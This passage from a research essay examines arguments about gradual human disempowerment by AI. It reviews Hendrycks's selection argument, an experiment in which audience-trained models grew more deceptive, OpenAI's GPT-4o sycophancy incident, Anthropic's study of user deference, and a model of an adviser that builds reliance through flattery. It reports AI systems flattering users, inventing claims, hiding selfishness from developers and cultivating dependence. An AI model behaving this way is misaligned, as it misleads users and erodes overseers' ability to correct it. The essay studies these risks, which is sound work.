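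The commenter thought that persuasion had also played a part, and that this fitted the paper better. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them were sincerely convinced that they should share power. AI writers might convince people in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire's opinions partly because no equally witty writer flattered it. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so groups that favoured people might make equally engaging work with only 1% of the money spent on content. If readers preferred their message, it would prevail.

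This is not reassuring if, as Kulveit argues about culture, readers' preferences depend on what they have been reading. Experiments could show how much the other 99% of the content affects readers.

### Asking an AI what will happen

Greenblatt had made a simpler objection to the original paper. He argued that if developers can cheaply align an AI system with one person's intentions, people can ask such systems where a proposed arrangement will lead. If the answer is that everyone will lose power, they will choose another arrangement. Shareholders and ministers have selfish reasons to ask. Greenblatt did worry about human power grabs, but he expected very powerful people to ask for advice before the organisations they run could delude them.

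Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimated how free leaders are. He argued that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the organisations they appear to direct in exchange for status and money, mostly without noticing the bargain. He also imagined a well-behaved assistant confirming that the user's country was on the path to disempowerment and needed a massive reform of government, then explaining that it couldn't help destabilize the government because that would be illegal, and offering some advice on mental health.

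The joke identifies a real gap between an AI system that is safe by its developer's standards and one that will help a citizen against an institution. But it applies least to the people at the top, whose power is the point in dispute, since a head of government who wants to reform the government is acting legally.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that good AI advisers could make up for their users' lack of wisdom, an idea he calls a law of conservation of wisdom. An AI system that satisfies people's preferences will not supply the wisdom they lack, because some of them prefer to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. People also often want incompatible things, so an assistant may follow their wishes faithfully and still leave them miserable. An assistant could favour the wishes they would endorse on reflection, but then its developers would be supplying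 the wisdom, and it would be steering its users.

Byrnes considered both sides and said he was unsure, but his distinction clears up part of the dispute. Davidson tends to treat a disastrous result as evidence that the AI failed to represent its user. If an AI that obeys a short-sighted request counts as aligned, alignment will not prevent every disaster. Otherwise, preventing the resulting disaster is part of what "aligned" means.

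A different commenter tried to do without perfect alignment, and listed three conditions that would make total disempowerment unlikely:

- AI systems don't lie outrageously or tamper with measurements when their creators want to prevent it ("baseline alignment").
- Nobody powerful gives AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before they are fully aligned.
- No global war breaks out that makes a large risk of destroying humanity look worthwhile.

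Under these conditions, capital owners and politicians would know what their AI systems were doing and could change them. The commenter was not confident that the first condition would hold. He put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and the chance that it would tell serious lies even if it didn't scheme at perhaps 10%. Together, these guesses give about a 28% chance that the first condition fails. He also asked for one simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators. He wanted to know how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people.

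One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this, but thought that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions fully failing. He argued that ruthless optimisation can do great harm without outright lies. He also thought AI systems might gain decision-making power in practice without any legal rights, and he expected this to go wrong first. He had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing. And if every company in an industry did the same harmful thing to stay competitive, he thought, one informed chief executive couldn't stop it.

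He did not supply the story or explain in his reply how the owners themselves would lose the profits. His reply does show why knowledge may not be enough, since owners can see a harm and still go along with it if they would lose their position by stopping alone.

### What it costs to stay in charge

Krueger made this his main argument. He finds it quite easy to imagine powerful people losing control, because they might accept an offer to be rich and powerful for a hundred years if their AI then takes over their domain. Every such deal puts pressure on others, who need power in the short term to have any later. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail, because there is no obviously correct way to split the gains.

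Davidson thought this story relied on misalignment, because the leader could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger denied this, saying that people simply trade the distant future for the present. He said his true objection was that he expects severe trade-offs between safety and performance. People might know how to align AI and still not do it, because the aligned systems would be outcompeted.

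The first argument seems to need the second. If an AI system that returns control to its owner's chosen heirs works as well as one that keeps control, nobody has to accept Krueger's bargain. A person might not care who comes next, but rivals who did care would lose nothing by choosing the system that returns control. The bargain becomes hard to refuse only if that system works less well.

Greenblatt and another participant argued over how much power a group would lose by making sure its people stay in charge. The participant imagined two competing teams of people, each with an AI system. Every week, team A tells its system to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must be certain to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, and he predicted that this would be team A, whose people would no longer be in control.

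Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and what would happen if B's members told their system to make *them* as powerful as it could. He then worked through an example with invented numbers. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, so it leads half the time. If alignment is already solved, B loses almost nothing by keeping its people in charge. If it isn't, B spends a month on safety and stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which is true for two of the six months in the range. The month's work has an even chance of succeeding, so B wins and keeps control one time in six (1/3 × 1/2). That is a third of its one-in-two chance when alignment is already solved, but B takes this loss only once.

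Safeguards that slow a group's growth every year would eventually reduce its share of resources more than a one-time loss would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups start equal and one doubles its resources every year. If the other loses half its resources at the start and then grows just as fast, it permanently holds a third of the total. If it loses nothing at the start but its safeguards limit its growth to 90% a year, it holds 26% after 20 years and under 1% after 100. In the early years, though, its share is larger with the slower growth than with the one-time loss.

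Greenblatt said this was probably where they disagreed. He expected a one-time cost, and the other participant expected a permanent one. He also distinguished keeping control from keeping a job. In an example from the discussion, company A pays a human worker $5,000 a month and runs five automated workers for another $5,000, while company B runs ten automated workers for the same $10,000. Investors will prefer B, but the investors are people. Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output, and someone else objected that living as comfortably as today would take about 100%. If output grew twentyfold, these shares would fall to 0.05% and 5%. The owners could then afford to keep everyone else alive, though the argument doesn't show that they would have to.

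Duvenaud was more tentative than Krueger. He accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough to prevent disempowerment, and said the main question was how hard it is to coordinate. He asked whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If local governments in an arms race all had excellent AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The side with the weaker diplomat might also reject a complicated treaty for fear of losing out in the end.

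Duvenaud compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have honest human representatives, but the representatives can't do business as freely as other humans, and companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and the rent ruins them. Duvenaud invited others to say where the analogy fails. Davidson's reply to a similar comparison suggests it may fail because the human economy was never set up to provide for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would start out providing for people, some of whom would own it.

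*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that the problem could remain even if no company had a better AI system than an ordinary citizen. A company can design its systems to share information and strategies, but citizens' systems each serve a person with different aims, so coordinating them may be difficult. Individuals could lose ground to companies and states even as their own AI systems improved. This is a reasonable worry about citizens, but the companies still have owners, as in the pensioner's case.

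### How little of this concerns AI value drift

Both sides take the AI systems' values as more or less given. Davidson's route to power concentration passes the fixed-AI test because the systems serve their owners throughout, and the owners stop needing anyone else. Kulveit's route also passes because the systems faithfully serve an institution. When the two sides argue about misalignment, they mostly mean flaws the systems already have when people hand them power. One commenter said that even serious flaws might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. That makes the loss of people's economic role important to Davidson's misalignment scenarios too.

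Some examples in the exchange do involve changes in AI values. In Davidson's own best case, companies sell steadily more flattering products. This counts as AI value drift under the rule that includes successors, but the story would also work if the products were equally flattering from the start and people relied on them more and more. Duvenaud describes a government whose factions compete to edit the written principles of its AI system, until the system concentrates on the growth of some part of the state. The system's values change because an institution changes them. Greenblatt mentioned value drift directly and found it more plausible than the paper's scenario, unless people kept making substantial sacrifices to prevent it, but he did not think it was the problem the paper described.

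### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about words or values. No experiment will show whether an assistant that obeys a foolish request is aligned, or whether people who live well under a wise AI government have lost something important. Evidence could help settle other parts, though nobody in these discussions collected any.

The most useful thing to measure is how much performance models lose to alignment. Researchers could compare models with and without particular safeguards over several generations. If the performance gap closed, or appeared once and stayed the same size, that would support Greenblatt. If it widened as models took on more complex work, that would support Krueger.

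Experiments could also address Duvenaud's question about coordination. Groups with AI advisers of varying ability could play bargaining games or negotiate simulated arms treaties, to test whether better advisers lead to more agreements. Such games leave out the pride and secrecy of real governments, so success in them would be weaker evidence than failure. Records of how ministers and boards respond to warnings from AI systems would test Greenblatt's confidence in AI advice more directly.

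Auditors could test Kulveit's claim about institutions by giving a ministry's AI system a lawful instruction from the minister that conflicts with the department's routine targets, and seeing which it follows. They could also ask who has authority to change the system's instructions and how long a change takes. If ministers can redirect such systems quickly, Davidson's doubts about the disempowerment of rulers look justified.

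The forecasts are less helpful. One commenter gave about 40% for something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy taken together. Davidson guessed that gradual disempowerment is far less likely than extreme power concentration, and a combined figure is not evidence for or against his guess.

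## When competition changes the AI systems: Hendrycks's argument, an experiment and an incident

Two years before Davidson's notes, Hendrycks (2023), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would change AI values, which both sides of that exchange more or less took as given. In his account, companies and armies still want to beat their rivals, but the AI systems they use become more selfish because selfish systems win.

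### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks starts with the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks applies them to anything people copy and modify. In one of his examples, users left Internet Explorer for browsers with better features, and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

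He expects AI to meet all three conditions. Individuals, companies and armies will want different things from AI agents, so there will be many kinds of agent. Companies will also set different limits. One might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught.

Developers can easily make new AI systems that resemble earlier ones. They can copy a system exactly, adjust an earlier version or imitate a competitor's. Even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before.

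Some agents will then spread faster, because firms keep and copy the ones that do well. It helps an agent to be useful, to appear useful, or to be so embedded in a company's operations that nobody wants to switch it off. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker limits to generally do better, because they have more options.

Car designs meet the same three conditions, as Hendrycks points out, but they don't threaten to take over, so his conclusion needs two further premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon lose out. The second is that natural selection will be a dominant force in AI development, strong enough to weaken developers'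 safety measures.

An invented example shows how quickly a small advantage could add up. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 follows the "don't get caught" rule, and that in each generation firms copy such agents 20% more often than the rest. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes between generations. When copies are exact, the change equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, divided by the average number of copies. Here that is 0.00198 divided by 1.002, so the share of agents with this rule rises from 1% to about 1.2% in the first generation. It reaches 49% after 25 generations and 99% after 50, although no agent has changed its rule.

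Natural selection has also produced cooperation among people and other animals. Hendrycks doubts that it will lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals and people return favours when they expect to gain from it, but an AI system far more capable than any person would gain little from human help. Animals also make sacrifices for their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to people. Cooperative groups can outcompete selfish ones, but a group of only AI systems might outcompete one that included people.

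Most of this evidence comes from analogies with animals. Hendrycks's evidence from AI is the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that teach themselves and that nobody fully understands. Competition probably favoured the opaque systems, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish and may still do what its owner wants.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI system that does a job and leaves a person unemployed often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, includes systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Neither requires AI values to change. If those values never changed, firms would still hand decisions to AI, as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' account, but deception, power-seeking and looser limits would not spread. The distinctive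 part of Hendrycks's argument therefore fails the fixed-AI test.

The spread of selfish traits passes the fixed-institution test, because it could happen while firms' incentives stayed exactly as they are. The step from selfish AI to people losing control does not clearly pass, because Hendrycks's point about favours assumes that AI systems no longer gain much from people. If they still did, people could probably recover, as with Christiano's influence-seeking systems.

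### Replacing a model or changing one

In the invented example, the mix of values changes because firms replace one agent with another. A firm could get the same result by retraining its existing agent to follow the looser rule. Both count as AI value drift, but an auditor would need different methods to detect them. If firms are switching agents, an auditor could test every agent on the market each year and find that none had changed, so the auditor would also have to track how many firms use each one. If firms are retraining their agents, the auditor would have to test each product again after every update, even if its name stayed the same.

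### Breeders, buyers and what they select

One objection is that developers choose which AI systems to copy, and they can choose the helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI systems to domestic animals. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lewontin's three conditions hold for dogs, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred some dogs to fight, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

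Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He uses a broad meaning that includes breeding by people to show that it applies to AI, but relies on wild animals, which nobody bred, to show that it produces selfishness. This is a good objection because it means we can infer little from the three conditions alone about which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich add that AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow freely from one another and engineers can redesign a system in one step instead of waiting for many small variations.

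Hendrycks had replied to part of this in an appendix to his paper. He argues that the people who choose AI systems are under pressure, so they select what keeps them competitive in the short term, not what they would ideally want. If one developer breeds unselfish agents, another may sell a more selfish one that performs better. Once a society depends on a system, it may be too late to select against its unwanted traits, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

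Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well, but they see no reason this would favour selfishness.

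Whether buyers reward safety depends on whether they can see it. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but someone who takes flattering advice may never learn that an honest adviser would have said something else, and may prefer the flatterer. Hendrycks's distinction between being useful and appearing useful therefore matters more here than his comparison with lions.

The invented example also shows how much the outcome depends on the people who select. Suppose regulators find and remove a fifth of the agents with the looser rule in every generation. Their 20% advantage then becomes a 4% disadvantage (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), and after 25 generations their share has fallen from 1% to under 0.4%. If the regulators remove only a tenth, the looser agents still spread.

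Hendrycks also thinks that selfish agents, like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, may deceive developers by behaving well until after their release. Boudry and Friederich find this circular, because an agent would need to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness. They say an evolutionary explanation would require the deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. That is a reasonable demand for scheming agents, but a trait that users enjoy, such as flattery, can spread without being hidden.

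The critics accept that if AI systems escaped human control and reproduced on their own, as domestic animals do when they go feral, selection could make them as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry repeats that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he still calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He considers it better established than instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent system would seek power and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal.

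People's control over AI systems could weaken before any of them escaped. Hendrycks expects AI systems to take over some of the work of developing new ones, which would leave people with less influence over how the new systems behave. Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligent AI systems would probably direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Even if the systems did, they might not choose traits that are good for people.

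### What simulated customers and voters rewarded

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when an audience does the selecting. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. In all three markets, the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

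The training worked as follows:

1. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two messages, and wrote out some reasoning before each.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personas. Each wrote down some thoughts about the messages and chose one.
3. In a method called *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with its reasoning, and discarded the other.
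4. In a method called *text feedback*, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought.

They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items. The simulated audience chose between the two models' messages, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback, with the share of harmful messages before and after training. A model that was only as good as the original would win 50% of the contests.

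| Market and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
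| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The trained models won more often than the originals in every market, and nine of the ten measures of harm got worse. Rejection fine-tuning gave broadly similar results, with slightly smaller gains on average. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After text feedback, the model's pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", which wasn't in the product description. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

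The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised it by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures all come from Qwen, and they include the largest rise, 188.6% more disinformation.

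Percentage increases can also make small changes look large. Qwen's 188.6% increase is substantial, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, but Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is only from about 23 pitches to about 27. El and Zou repeated the grading three times and averaged the results, which reduces the noise in GPT-4o's judgments but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

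The measures are rough. The disinformation check flagged any quantitative claim missing from the source, even if it was true, and it missed false statements without numbers. El and Zou count populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people", as misalignment because it can oversimplify issues and increase polarisation, though they acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public feeling. A voter might reasonably consider such language normal campaigning, and more than a fifth of the original models' statements already contained it.

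It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences. After rejection fine-tuning, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to about 15, although it won only 50.1% of its sales contests. Further training may make a model less careful whatever the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages could test this, but El and Zou do not report one.

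They repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a town or the country, instead of by biography. The trained models gained about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average only because it rose a lot in one of the four trained models and fell in the other three. So a model can apparently become more persuasive without becoming less honest, depending on what its audience likes.

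A simulated audience lacks much of what keeps sellers and politicians honest. The simulated customers chose once between two pitches, and could not return a watch case that turned out to be plastic or leave an angry review. El and Zou suggest that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

They did test one result on people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared pitches from the original Llama model with pitches from the version trained by text feedback, and said which made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the p-value of 0.00016 overstates the strength of the evidence. The participants were also answering a survey and didn't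 spend any money. The test supports the finding about persuasion in sales, but it didn't cover elections or social media, or measure whether people would punish deception.

The experiment is close to a laboratory version of the fixed-institution test. The models changed while the audience's preferences stayed the same, and if the models had been frozen, the harms would have stayed at their original rates. But the experiment is about honesty, and it provides little evidence about whether people would lose influence over society. The simulated voters still chose the winner, although with worse information.

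When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job because of its political content, but it accepted the sales and social media jobs. A developer that controls the training can therefore block some kinds of selection, but nobody has that control over open-weight models. El and Zou trained each of their open-weight models in one or two hours on a single chip, which many companies could afford.

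### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had meanwhile trained a widely used model partly on the approval of real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, reported that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

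To update a model of this kind, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts and scores the answers with several *reward signals*, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

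OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish tests that separated the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. User approval is a plausible cause, but the incident was not a controlled experiment. The update also can't explain the start of the spiral personas that Lopez studied, because those cases had begun to rise several weeks earlier.

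OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive signals from users and released the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

So user approval affected the model twice, once as a reward in training and again as evidence that the model was ready. If users like an agreeable model for the wrong reasons, a trial that measures whether they like it can't reveal the problem. Users may also approve of conversations in which they hand over their judgment, and such a trial would count those as successes.

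By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

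### Which side changed, and why a rollback was possible

OpenAI changed its training recipe, but its basic incentive to make people like ChatGPT was the same before the update and after the rollback, so the incident passes the fixed-institution test. It fails the fixed-AI test because users would not have received the more sycophantic answers if OpenAI had kept the earlier version.

The GPT-4o incident supports only part of Hendrycks's argument. He predicted that AI systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear, because developers reward answers that people believe are right. But OpenAI's account does not mention pressure from rival companies, so the incident is evidence about training on approval rather than competition between firms. The trait that spread was also excessive docility rather than a drive for power. GPT-4o was a domesticated system in Boudry and Friederich's terms,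 since people controlled every stage of its development, but they still introduced this fault.

The rollback shows that an institution could still correct this kind of drift. The correction was quick because the change was large enough to notice within a weekend, and OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, so it had a standard to compare the new behaviour with. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers and had kept the earlier version, so it could switch everyone back in about a day.

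Smaller changes would be harder to catch. Suppose an adviser misses 10% of the problems in its users' plans, and each update raises that figure by 4 percentage points. If testers compare each version only with the previous one and notice only changes of 5 points or more, six updates would raise the figure to 34% undetected. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the drift at the second update. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new training, so testers could have made this comparison within a single product.

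OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen even a year earlier. So besides the company's change to the model in April, users had been coming to depend on it more.

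## People who defer to AI advice: conversation data and two models

People who rely more on AI advice may lose influence over their own decisions even if the models stay the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had written the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

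### Losing control within a conversation

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. By this standard, a prisoner with few choices who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values may be less disempowered than a millionaire.

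Their example is a plan to clear a forest for a local development. After talking to a chatbot, a resident might believe the site is scrubland when it contains endangered species. She might know about the species but feel pressed to put economic needs first. Or she might want to protect the forest but, short of time, submit a chatbot-drafted comment that doesn't express her view.

Researchers can't determine a person's values from a transcript, so the team mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their own health, but it does no harm if they act in the patient's interest.

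The classification worked as follows:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. It discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
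3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user's regret.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that nobody had to read individual users' chats.

The table gives the share of all conversations with signs that harm had actually followed.

| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Signs of actual harm |
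|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe disempowerment potential was rare. Its most common form, the potential to distort users' beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

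In these conversations, Claude would agree emphatically with something the user already believed, and the user would come back with a larger claim. This was more common than Claude inventing facts, which it rarely did. In cases of distorted action, users asked what to say to someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent such messages later wrote "it wasn't me." The most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

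These rates are rough. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and a rating within one level 96% of the time. But an error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which changes the topic figures. The severe figures are even harder to check. If Opus wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as a severe case of distorted beliefs, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases, and a sample of 50 can't rule that out. Screening, however, lowered the rates. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method rated moderate or severe.

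### Why the rate rose in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They classified more than 500,000 of these, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

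A shift in topics explains at most part of the increase. Conversations about high-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. The data can't show whether the rest came from the models, the users or a change in who left ratings. Testing each explanation would require different data.

| Possible cause | Evidence so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models behave differently | The sharp rise came around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, with no sudden jump | Each model's replies to the same saved messages; a trial that assigns users at random to an old or a new model |
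| Users behave differently | More conversations showed vulnerability, though users may just have become readier to mention it | The same people's conversations over a year with a model that doesn't change |
| Different people leave ratings | Better models may draw fewer complaints about simple errors | A random sample of all conversations every month, alongside the rated ones |

A change in who leaves ratings could raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential, even if the number of such conversations stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model then cuts the complaints to 100, the 50 conversations make up 6.25% of the ratings instead of 5%.

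Anthropic could check for this without keeping anyone's conversations longer, by classifying a random sample each month before deleting it and keeping only the totals. Separating the effects of users and models is harder because each affects the other. A more sympathetic model may attract people in distress, whose conversations carry more risk. Randomly assigning users to models would at least measure the model's effect during the trial.

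### What users liked

Users gave thumbs-up ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. Ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, apparently because they hadn't noticed the errors.

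Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the finding suggests that training on user approval, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, could also encourage deference.

Sharma and colleagues tested a less direct signal, a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people prefer so that developers can use its scores in training. The one they tested had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited deference, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed as the groups grew. Training with this preference model would probably not have taught an AI to give disempowering answers, but it would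 not have removed the tendency either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

### From private decisions to influence over society

A person can meet every condition for situational empowerment and still have no influence over society. In the invented country where the state came to rely very little on wage taxes, a citizen might fully understand this and vote according to her own values, yet achieve little by voting. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, and they call it the more permanent and structural of the two.

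They connect the two through competition. They expect teams of people and AI assistants to compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the assistant drafts, and the teams win because they are faster, more of the work that matters to the economy and culture will stop reflecting what anyone values. This can happen without any model's values changing. But the argument needs evidence about people at work, and the highest rates in the study came from conversations about relationships. Nobody has shown that the winning teams are the ones that defer most.

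### An adviser that can only talk

Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user who checked Claude's advice in January still did so in June. Oberman (2026) models such a change mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He is testing an old idea in AI safety called *boxing*, which holds that a system that can only answer questions is safe because people are free to ignore it.

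The model works in rounds:

1. The adviser sends a message. With probability ε, the person does what it says. Otherwise the person does what they had already planned. We can call ε the person's reliance.
2. Reliance then changes. Next round it equals (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε), where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the message builds it.
3. The adviser earns approval from the user. Users who already rely on it second-guess it less and approve more.
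4. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that does. Flattery is one example.
5. The adviser follows whichever plan earns the most approval in total, with later rounds counting for less.

In Oberman's worked example, the first less useful message lowers approval by 0.1 units immediately. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before. These discounted gains total about 0.097 units over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the message raises the discounted total only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

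Oberman correctly presents the switch between 15 and 16 rounds as a change in the best policy, but it changes the outcome very little. With 16 rounds, the adviser sends just one message of this kind, because only 14 rounds would remain after a second, too few to make it worthwhile. Reliance reaches 1%. His formulas for the case where reliance never fades show that the danger lies in longer relationships.

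| Length of the relationship | Messages sent to build reliance | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds, then a memory wipe | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds, then a memory wipe | 1 | 1% |
| No end, each round counts 5% less | 64 | 47% |
| No end, each round counts 1% less | 229 | 90% |

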